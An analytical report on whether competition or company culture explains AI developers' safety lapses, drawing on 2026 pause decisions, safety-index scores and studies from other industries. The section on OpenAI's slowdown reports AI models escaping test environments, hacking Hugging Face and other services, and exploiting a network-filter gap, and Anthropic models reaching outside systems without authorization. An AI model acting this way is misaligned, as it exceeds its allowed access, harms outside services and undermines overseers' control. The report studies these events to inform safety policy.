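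On that account, the launch and the lapse were also largely one decision. Once OpenAI had settled on 13 May, its testers had nine days. The company could have chosen a later date, so it would be misleading to say that the launch caused the hurried tests. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that Anthropic, Cohere and Google had recently released models they said matched or surpassed GPT-4 on some tests, so OpenAI had reason to hurry. Google's conference also threatened to take publicity from OpenAI, but the company could have given up some publicity to finish the tests.

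The best evidence that competitive pressure mattered is that Murati had previously allowed delays to give safety teams extra time, but refused when Google was about to present its new products. However, the company's priorities may also have shifted in the meantime, since Altman had returned in November 2023 after the board tried to remove him, and the company was hiring many more people from commercial fields.

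Developers time their launches against one another, so lapses would cluster around rival launches even if competition never affected safety work. If a company always published its safety reports three weeks late and always launched a few days after its rivals, every late report would follow a rival's launch. The reports would have been just as late if no rival had released anything.

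## How developers differ under shared pressure

Rivals launch models so often that the timing of a lapse is weak evidence of its cause. Kelley's first question is whether others in the same situation do the same thing. That comparison is more promising because the leading AI developers share many rivals, laws and customers. Some of them consistently score better than others on safety, which suggests lasting differences between them, but the retreat of four developers from the same promise suggests a common cause.

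### Stable rankings, at least at the top

In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. The other ten companies met between 4 and 16. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of the most advanced models.

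Companies in the fiercest race had the best records, while Apple, which hardly takes part in it, had the worst. This counts against a simple version of the pressure explanation. But part of the gap exists because frontier developers have more models to write about and more people to do the writing, and because Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The order within the leading group is also uncertain, because the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, and only five indicators separate OpenAI from Meta.

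For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. Each expert graded the companies by area and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged the grades, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth none. The table compares the results with those of the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), for which eight experts used 35 indicators, and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). Each company's rank is in brackets.

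| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 2.64 (1) | 2.67 (1) | 2.66 (1) |
| **OpenAI** | 2.10 (2) | 2.31 (2) | 2.28 (2) |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.76 (3) | 2.08 (3) | 2.01 (3) |
| **Meta** | 1.06 (5) | 1.10 (6) | 1.32 (4) |
| **Z.ai** | 0.62 (6) | 1.12 (5) | 0.88 (5) |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | Not graded | 0.98 (8) | 0.87 (6) |
| **xAI** | 1.23 (4) | 1.17 (4) | 0.65 (7) |
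| **DeepSeek** | 0.37 (7) | 1.02 (7) | 0.47 (8) |
| **Mistral** | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 (9) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked first, second and third in every edition of the index. For the eight companies in both of the last two editions, the rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Almost all of that correlation comes from the top three. Among the other five it is only 0.1, partly because their winter scores were so close that their order meant little. The index is therefore evidence of a lasting gap between the three leaders and everyone else, but not of a fixed order throughout the industry.

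Meta's score rose while the company was under heavy pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 4 model of April 2025 was widely considered a dud, and that the company then spent billions of dollars on a new research unit. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reports that Meta scored 0.65 in the first edition of the index, in 2024, so its score has since doubled. The experts noticed a change in Meta's attitude to AI risk after a leadership reshuffle. This is consistent with leaders shaping a company's disposition, although Meta also started in last place and had plenty of room to improve.

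xAI went the other way. Its grades for governance and for information sharing each fell by a full letter, and it did not answer the institute's survey.

### Four retreats from the promise to pause

The same experts criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for retreating from their promises to pause, but the companies did so at different times and to different degrees.

The experts counted OpenAI's competitor clause of April 2025 as a retreat, although the company kept its promise to halt development at the Critical level.

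Google DeepMind's retreat is harder to date. Under its first framework, published in May 2024, the company would either put development or deployment on hold or adopt additional protocols if a model approached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready (Google DeepMind, 2024). It had therefore never promised to pause in every such case. The Future of Life Institute judged that by the April 2026 version, the company had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments. The company also strengthened other rules in that version. It now tracks some risks earlier and has raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

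Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and Meta rewrote its framework six weeks later. In the July 2025 version, Meta had promised that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The matching sentence in the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* no longer mentions stopping and refers only to a table of measures. The table could still include a stop, so the new sentence alone does not prove that Meta has dropped the commitment.

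Meta also made its framework stricter in one respect. Its thresholds now depend mainly on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, rather than "uniquely enable" it. This should bring more models under its rules, including some that only match a rival's. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous". Meta announced it on the day it released Muse Spark, the model that was supposed to make the company competitive again. That timing fits the pressure explanation, but a company about to publish a safety report on a new model also has an ordinary reason to update its rules.

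Later statements by the leading companies point more clearly to rivalry. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that this support depended on several well-funded companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms that others could verify. The companies now tied a pause to what other developers did, rather than mainly to the state of their own safeguards, as their frameworks once had.

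### Imitation and law as other common causes

Competition may not be the reason if four companies retreat from their safety commitments together. They could also be imitating one another, since the commitments spread that way. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones.

If companies copied the promise, they may also have copied the retreat from it. The dates only partly support this. Karnofsky was already pushing for Anthropic's rewrite before OpenAI added its clause, so OpenAI's change cannot have started that effort. Meta had six weeks to react to Anthropic, which was enough time to delete two words but very little to write a new framework.

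Imitation and competitive pressure also overlap. Imitation is a separate cause when a company copies a rival's retreat from a safety commitment because retreating now looks respectable. It is a result of competitive pressure when the company retreats because being the only one to keep the commitment would now put it at a greater disadvantage.

Competitive pressure should mainly spread weaker rules, whereas imitation should spread strict ones too. Strict rules did spread between 2023 and 2025, so developers clearly do imitate each other. However, companies copied the promise to pause when their models were far from the danger thresholds and the promise was very easy to keep. They weakened it as their models came closer. Imitation alone does not explain that change, but the growing difficulty of keeping the promise does.

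SB 53 may also have contributed. Breaking a promise in a published framework can now lead to a fine, so even a company without rivals might want to remove a promise it was unsure of keeping. This could apply to Meta, but it is a weaker explanation for Anthropic, which has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that uses the legal definitions of risk. It hardly fits OpenAI, which made its change before the law existed.

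Companies other than these four also promised to halt, and the Future of Life Institute's index covers only five of the companies with frameworks. If developers further from the frontier have kept their conditions, that would support the pressure explanation, because they have less to lose by doing so. If they have dropped them too, imitation or law would look like a more likely explanation.

### Why neither pattern settles the matter

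The developers do not face equal pressure, since OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside capital far more than Google and Meta do. A difference in pressure that lasts for years can produce a stable ranking, just as a difference in culture can. But the two companies that depend most on investors score highest, and their need for capital cannot explain this unless it makes them more careful. It might do so if their investors and customers value a reputation for safety.

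Their promises also differ in ambition. Google DeepMind had always reserved an alternative to pausing, so it had less to give up than Anthropic. Suppose one developer promises safeguards rated 9 out of 10 and delivers 7, while another promises 4 and delivers 4. Only the first has lapsed, but its models are better protected.

The index mostly measures the quality of a company's practices and gives much less weight to whether it kept its word, so a company can score high despite a serious lapse. Between the winter and summer editions, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, and Meta's from D+ to C−, although the experts criticized both for backing away from pausing. Anthropic had added outside reviews and regular risk reports in the meantime, and the experts may have given these more weight than the promise it dropped.

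Reputation may have influenced the grades too. The experts could see which company each piece of evidence came from, and six of the seven had also graded the winter edition. Experts who already thought of Anthropic as the careful company might have read ambiguous policies in its favour both times, and their unchanged opinions would then explain the stable ranking. Hiding the names would not help much, since people who follow the industry would recognize most of the documents.

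Wang and colleagues left less room for this kind of bias by using yes-or-no indicators with written criteria. They still ranked OpenAI and Anthropic above Google, and Google above Meta, which suggests that the experts' ranking reflects more than reputation. But both studies reward disclosure. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places in its ranking. Mistral, which came last, argues in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the grading penalizes open models, for which customers can build their own safety controls.

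The Future of Life Institute warns that a document-based index may undervalue safety culture. Its closest measure of culture is an indicator of whether staff feel able to report safety concerns, based on leaders' behaviour and past incidents. The experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not upheld their own whistleblowing policies. Such failures are probably better evidence about culture than the quality of a framework, but they only become known when an employee speaks out.

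### Culture as a response to pressure

Pressure and culture may also interact, with culture determining how much an organization gives up when the pressure rises. A careful company and a careless one may both finish their safety tests in a quiet month, but the careless one is more likely to cut them short when finishing would delay an important launch.

Suppose a company's chance of a lapse at each launch is its sensitivity to pressure multiplied by the pressure it faces. A careful company has a sensitivity of 2% and a careless one has a sensitivity of 6%.

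| | Chance of a lapse at pressure 1 | Chance of a lapse at pressure 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful company** | 2% | 10% |
| **Careless company** | 6% | 30% |

The gap between the companies grows from 4 percentage points to 20. It would stay the same if the effects of culture and pressure simply added together.

When the effects of culture and pressure multiply, it makes little sense to ask what share of the careless company's 30% comes from culture. Giving it the careful company's culture would lower the figure by 20 points, and reducing the pressure from 5 to 1 would lower it by 24. These reductions add up to 44 points, more than the original 30, because either change alone would prevent some of the same lapses. Someone who blames culture and someone who blames competition could therefore both be right about what would have prevented a particular lapse.

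The retreat from pausing only partly fits this view. All four companies moved in the same direction but by different amounts, as we would expect if they responded differently to a shared pressure. But if a good culture weakens the response to pressure, Anthropic, which has the highest safety grades, should have given up the least, and it made the most explicit retreat. Its defenders could reply that it had promised the most, so any move towards its rivals' practices would be large. Deciding between these readings would require observing the same developers under both high and low pressure.

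### Schedule pressure and the loss of Columbia

Investigators have documented this combination of causes in much more detail at NASA than anyone has at an AI company. The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck its left wing during the launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, examined internal messages and interviewed staff as well as studying the wreckage.

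The International Space Station's rising costs had damaged NASA's credibility with the White House and Congress when the agency committed to completing the station's core by 19 February 2004. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to the date. In October 2002, foam from another shuttle's tank hit one of its boosters, but managers did not require a fix before the next flight. After foam struck Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigation board concluded that managers' concern about the strike was mostly about the schedule, not the danger to the shuttle.

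The deadline only partly explains what happened to the engineers' concerns. The engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA's normal rule required proof that it was safe. The board blamed NASA's culture and structure for the accident as much as the foam. It also traced that culture partly to many years of tight budgets and schedules, which had helped create the habits that made later pressure so dangerous.

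The board recommended that NASA adopt a flight schedule that matched its resources, which would reduce the pressure. It also recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost, which would help NASA withstand whatever pressure remained. At an AI developer, the equivalent of that authority would be a safety team that could delay a launch without answering to the people who had promised the launch date.

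The case supports the view that culture and pressure combine, but it does not prove that they multiply each other's effects. Foam had damaged shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA had come to accept it long before anyone set the 2004 deadline. That looks like a habit that persisted regardless of the pressure, although NASA had earlier deadlines too. The board was also explaining the disaster in hindsight, which makes warnings look clearer than they were. NASA's deadline for finishing the station was more like a promise to investors than a competitor's launch, since NASA was not racing a rival.

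### Pressure that developers choose

NASA's leaders had accepted the 2004 deadline themselves. AI developers likewise create some of the pressure they face, for example by signing contracts for computing power. If a company's disposition leads it to make such commitments, treating pressure and disposition as separate causes understates the effect of disposition.

Suppose two companies are equally sensitive to pressure, each with a 2% chance of a lapse per unit of pressure. One signs large computing contracts and promises its investors an early launch, which raises its pressure to 5 units. The other plans more cautiously and faces 2 units. Their chances of a lapse are 10% and 4%. A researcher who compared them at equal pressure would find no difference and attribute the lapses to the situation, even though the more aggressive company's own decisions created the whole gap.

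Hermle and Leicht would answer that such decisions are not really free, because a developer has to stay at the frontier. This is more convincing for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no other large business to fall back on, than for Meta, which does. Meta could have given up the race after Llama 4 but chose to spend billions of dollars on returning to it, so it bears more responsibility for the pressure it faced in April 2026.

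The same objection applies to the four retreats from pausing. A company unwilling to accept this much pressure would have left the frontier or never joined it, so it would not be among the four. The four may have behaved similarly partly because they were all willing to race in the first place. Kelley's first question cannot reveal that willingness, because every company in the comparison shares it. Revealing it would require a comparison with companies that had the resources to race and decided not to, but such companies have had little reason to promise a pause.

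## Restraint that carried a competitive cost

Developers that keep competing sometimes hold back even when it puts them at a disadvantage, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Such cases should be very rare if, as a strong version of the pressure explanation holds, a developer will always give up a safeguard that makes it lose ground to close rivals.

But restraint is no easier to interpret than a lapse. Regulators, employees and future shareholders can all push a company towards caution, so a pause may reflect those pressures rather than a good safety culture. A case is most informative if the company's rivals kept going and it had no strong reason to pause other than safety.

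### OpenAI's slowdown of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Constantin, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI at first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using the internet in its research systems. It also halted some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards.

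On 6 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the break-in. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security controls and paused all Astra work that did not yet meet them.

By the time OpenAI described the whole slowdown on 18 August, it had already resumed some of the work. The table shows when it resumed each kind of work.

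| What OpenAI held back | Main reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release** | The Hugging Face break-in | After two weeks, by 18 August |
| **Astra work below the new security standard** | Astra's possible Critical rating | Gradually, as OpenAI moved the work to more secure systems |
| **Its largest planned reinforcement learning run** | Doubts about the safety and security of the training environment | 28 August |
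| **Some smaller experimental runs** | Not stated | Still on hold on 1 September |
| **Astra's release** | Unfinished protections against misuse and unauthorized actions | 3 September |

OpenAI continued to use extra computing power for safety after the slowdown. Automated systems now check what its most capable models do during risky work and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If running monitored models took up half of a company's computing power, the company would need about 10% more in total to do the same work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers.

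The slowdown was still fairly limited. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, and Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced its possible Critical rating.

It is unclear how far OpenAI fell behind its rivals. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but its posts on the slowdown don't mention a rival launch overtaking it or customers leaving. At least one close rival kept going. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August Anthropic said it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

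Customers seem to have waited for Astra. About a week after its release, demand was so high that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A delay of a few weeks therefore probably lost the company more research time than sales.

### Why OpenAI may have slowed down

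OpenAI's own rules explain part of the Astra slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI followed the rule even though ignoring it would have brought a major product out sooner, which counts against the strong version of the competitive pressure explanation.

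It is less clear that OpenAI obeyed the framework's requirement to halt development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. It announced new controls within a day and paused only the work that did not meet them, so its compliance depends on whether those controls count as the required safeguards. The requirement also does not explain the two-week halt, which OpenAI attributes to the break-in.

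After the break-in, carrying on as before may have been riskier for OpenAI than stopping. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, counts at least three escapes by OpenAI's agents in three weeks. A company would not have to be unusually careful to stop after three escapes. Another escape could have brought lawsuits or harsher laws, and US lawmakers were already stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office (2026).

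Competition may even have been a reason to pause, because developers compete for researchers as well as customers. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

The effect of OpenAI's planned share offering is harder to predict, because investors would have disliked another accident but might also have disliked a late product.

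OpenAI may also have been far enough ahead to wait. According to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), OpenAI revealed five days after releasing Astra that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader chooses more safety when its lead is larger, so a cautious leader fits the pressure explanation well. But rivals also had unreleased models, and outsiders cannot compare them with OpenAI's.

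The evidence about OpenAI's culture is mixed. The company disclosed Astra's possible rating the day after reaching its conclusion, when it could have waited for firmer results. A company with good habits would do that. However, OpenAI had also left a model unmonitored because it had underestimated the model.

Anthropic faced similar competition and did not pause, despite its higher safety grades. Its models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems, but only after someone had given them internet access by mistake. The two companies' choices that month probably had more to do with their recent accidents than with their characters.

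### A second pause and a claim about its cost

OpenAI soon paused again. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), on 20 September a model found a gap in the network filter around its training environment and used it to reach an outside chatbot. Five days later OpenAI announced that it had paused training and testing of its latest models, along with any use of them with outside tools.

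OpenAI again paused frontier model training after an incident, according to a Chinese news report, 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI said it would abandon the affected training run and start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. This meant giving up some training it had already paid for, even though it considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones. ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for programmers carried on as normal.

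On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that this pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The August post had mentioned cost and delay but had not compared OpenAI with its rivals.

The September pause is somewhat stronger evidence against the strong version. OpenAI had already put off its share offering, so a wish to look responsible to new shareholders is a poor explanation for the pause. Fear of regulation remains plausible, because Congress was paying more attention to AI than in the summer.

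OpenAI also had a reason to stress that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. In the same November post, it argued that developers need shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and that argument would have been weaker if the pause had not set it back.

### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos and its later delay

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at finding security flaws, only to selected partners instead of selling it to everyone. In June, Amodei wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that models like it could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure.

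The restriction presumably cost Anthropic sales, but it did not have to slow the company's research, because Anthropic could keep training new models and using Mythos itself. Anthropic had underestimated its computing needs before, so it may not have been able to serve everyone anyway. Selling a tool that criminals could use to attack banks would also have risked lawsuits and regulation. If no rival had a comparable model yet, the customers Anthropic turned away had no better alternative.

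The response of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, is harder to reconcile with the strong version. OpenAI could have offered a similar model to the customers Anthropic had turned away, but it also restricted access, according to the news site gentic.news, which wrote in May that the industry now treated Anthropic's approach as a template. In September OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Restraint puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rival does the same. But both companies may have restricted access simply because they feared the same lawsuits.

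In November Anthropic slowed its own research. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

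Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei had previously called for 60 days.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay could use up almost half of it. OpenAI's two-week halt in reinforcement learning would have used up about 15%. Both figures are upper limits, because neither company stopped all its research.

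A written rule does not seem to explain Anthropic's delay, because in its policy Anthropic commits to holding a model back when it has a clear lead, and Amodei described a close race. Anthropic also had no accident to respond to, so the delay is the best evidence of a cautious disposition in any of these cases.

However, defenders of the pressure explanation can reasonably discount this delay as evidence against it. Anthropic had just completed its record share offering, so it needed new capital less urgently than at almost any other time. Amodei was also asking Congress for a speed limit on AI development, and a voluntary delay made that request more credible. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that pretraining would otherwise have started in November, and in early December the company still had weeks to change its mind.

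### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct that evening.

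Some of their own researchers had been pushing for this. Six days earlier, Pachocki had written that no developer could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, then resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build systems that people might not be able to control.

Most of what the four leaders supported depended on others joining. The table separates this from what each company did or promised to do alone.

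| Developer | Steps it took or promised alone | What it supported if others joined |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and later the delay in pretraining | Common safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress |
| **OpenAI** | Access for outside evaluators, a postponed share offering, and the second pause | A slower pace, and later shared limits on how far AI may surpass people |
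| **Google DeepMind** | None in Hassabis's statement | The general direction of Amodei's plan |
| **xAI, now called SpaceXAI** | None in Musk's statement | The same plan, in one sentence |

The endorsements are poor evidence for either explanation. A company that would slow down if its rivals did has good reason to call for a joint slowdown, but so does one that expects no agreement and wants to look responsible. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made a similar point that evening when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were a bid to shape regulation in their own favour.

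Altman had already conceded part of this argument when he said, according to ABC News, that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on AI safety. The second pause and Anthropic's delay were partial answers to Sacks, but OpenAI's pause followed an accident and Anthropic's delay came 11 weeks later.

Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it did not choose. The US midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. But the Trump administration opposed this, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that week that the United States could not pause because China would not. Political pressure is therefore a better explanation for the companies' public statements than for any delay they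 accepted.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) also reports a commercial reason for caution. Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence in American developers. If customers and voters punish the whole industry for one company's accident, each developer gains something from its own restraint, though it also gains from other developers' restraint.

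Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian states, mainly China. In November he wrote that US developers were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead were that long, a six-week delay could use up about an eighth to a quarter of it. A few such delays would bring Anthropic close to the point where Amodei thinks slowing down becomes dangerous.

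Agreement on details has been slow. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every leading developer to agree. OpenAI's November proposal would require a developer to show that it has enough safeguards before its models pass each new capability threshold. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Until someone fills these gaps, no developer could clearly break such a commitment.

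### What would refute a modest version

These cases contradict the strong version of the explanation. Developers with close rivals did accept delays, and at least one did so without being prompted by an accident or a clear rule. In a more modest version, competitive pressure makes restraint rarer and shorter but does not always prevent it.

That version easily fits what happened in 2026. The halts in training lasted weeks rather than months. OpenAI halted training after accidents, and Anthropic did so when it had plenty of cash. The boldest proposals applied only if everyone joined.

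The modest version could be made to fit any outcome if its supporters say that every pause did little competitive harm and every lapse resulted from unbearable pressure. To avoid this circular reasoning, they would need to estimate, before knowing what a developer decided, how much waiting would hurt its competitive position.

They could then test whether developers show restraint less often when it puts them at a greater competitive disadvantage. Suppose developers carry out the safety delays their rules require in nine of ten cases when they lead by six months, but in only four of ten when a rival is less than a month behind. If the cases were otherwise similar, that would support the modest version. If the figure were seven of ten in both situations over many launches, the modest version would be wrong about rivals, even if executives often blamed them.

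The modest version of the competitive-pressure explanation allows for exceptions, so it could still be true if one developer held back a finished model for six months, without an accident or a law forcing it to, and lost customers and investors while its rivals kept releasing models. It would be false if several developers regularly did this and were no quicker to release models when waiting was expensive.

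OpenAI's monitoring could provide an earlier test, because the company pays for it every day. If OpenAI reduced the monitoring soon after a rival released a clearly better model, without having found a cheaper method that worked as well, competition would be a likely reason. If it kept paying for the monitoring while behind, a large lead could no longer explain its caution.

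## How studies of other industries separated competition from culture

Researchers have tried to separate competition from culture in fields with far more data than the AI industry, including car inspection, laboratory science, aviation, diplomacy and banking. Their studies rely on two kinds of comparison.

Researchers can compare businesses that face the same situation. If two car inspection stations on the same street have the same rivals, rules and customers, but one cheats far more, the reason probably lies in the station itself. Researchers can also follow one business as its situation changes. If a station keeps the same owner and staff but starts cheating after a rival opens next door, the rival is a likely cause.

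Both comparisons can mislead. Two stations on the same street may differ in more than their culture, for example because one tests older cars. A station may also get a new manager in the same month that a rival opens. Much of the work in these studies is ruling out such alternative explanations.

### More rivals and more lenient inspections

New York State licenses private stations to test cars' emissions. Drivers prefer lenient stations because a failed test can mean expensive repairs, but passing a car that should fail is illegal. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines whether stations become more lenient when they have more competitors, using records of 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010.

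The state fixes the price of a test, so a station cannot attract drivers by charging less, but it can by passing their cars. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a station that loses an owner may also lose years of repair work.

For each station, Bennett and colleagues counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They then compared pass rates, taking account of each car's model, age, mileage and area. With each additional rival, the pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher. Only 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to roughly one fewer failure in every 80. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had had a rival nearby.

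Stations in crowded areas might have higher pass rates for reasons other than competition, such as learning tricks from their neighbours. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars or university vans. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.

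Another check compared older and newer cars, which faced different rules. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer shortly before the test, but this also leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete self-checks and newer cars with only one, so the older cars were easier to cheat with. Additional rivals raised pass rates for older cars but hardly affected those for newer ones. If the increase came from drivers in crowded areas looking after their cars better, newer cars should have passed more often too.

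Pass rates at stations in their first year rose about four times as steeply with the number of rivals as those at established stations. The situation could explain this, because new stations have few loyal customers and 40% of them closed within a year. But people willing to cheat may also be more likely to open a station in a crowded market, in which case disposition would be part of the explanation.

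The study's weakest assumption is that the number of nearby rivals is unrelated to how lenient a station would be without them. Owners choose where to open, and a lenient owner might prefer a busy street with many rivals. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot prove competition caused the leniency.

### The same scientists and airlines under different pressure

A study can avoid part of this problem by following the same actor through different situations. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, did this with biologists who determine the shapes of proteins, asking whether the race to publish first leads to worse science.

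Biologists deposit protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. The scores measure the quality of the work, regardless of how important the protein is. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures and measured each project's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result. They based the predictions on facts known before the project, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

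They then compared a project at the 90th percentile of this scale with one at the 10th. The more important project was about 60% more likely to end in a race between teams. Its scientists finished more than two months sooner, and its quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. A drop of that size would move an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter.

Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, because careless scientists might prefer famous proteins. Important projects were still worse than less important ones, though the gap shrank by about a quarter. Differences in scientists' general standards cannot explain the remaining gap, since it is between projects led by the same person.

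Important proteins might also be harder to work on. Adjusting for their size hardly changed the result, but size captures only part of the difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore used a comparison group of publicly funded teams tasked with mapping as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they had less reason to care about being first. The quality of their work also fell as importance rose, but much less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two groups, a drop of 0.4 standard deviations, to competition.

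That figure depends on the assumption that hidden difficulties affected both groups equally. This is uncertain because the publicly funded teams mostly worked on simpler and less studied proteins. If those teams also cared somewhat about being first, the true effect of competition would be larger than 0.4.

Hill and Stein added an experiment that does not need this assumption. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told them, at random, that a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely to be working on it. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and they planned slightly fewer quality checks. The random assignment makes differences in character an unlikely explanation. However, the project was imaginary, and only about a tenth of the invited scientists completed the survey.

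Financial pressure can also affect safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether airlines have more accidents after less profitable years. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher in one year was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate the next year. At early-1980s rates, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

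Good managers might produce both profits and safety, in which case a lack of money would not be the cause of poor safety. Rose tested this by comparing each airline with its own long-run average. The link between profits and safety became stronger, which counts against the idea that it exists only because some airlines are consistently better run than others. But an airline can change its managers, and a better team could raise both profits and safety within a few years.

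Rose's weakest assumption is that nothing else links last year's profits to this year's accidents. An airline with an ageing fleet, for example, might lose passengers first and have more accidents later. The link between profits and accidents was strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among the six largest. She suggests that large airlines may have easier access to money or face closer supervision.

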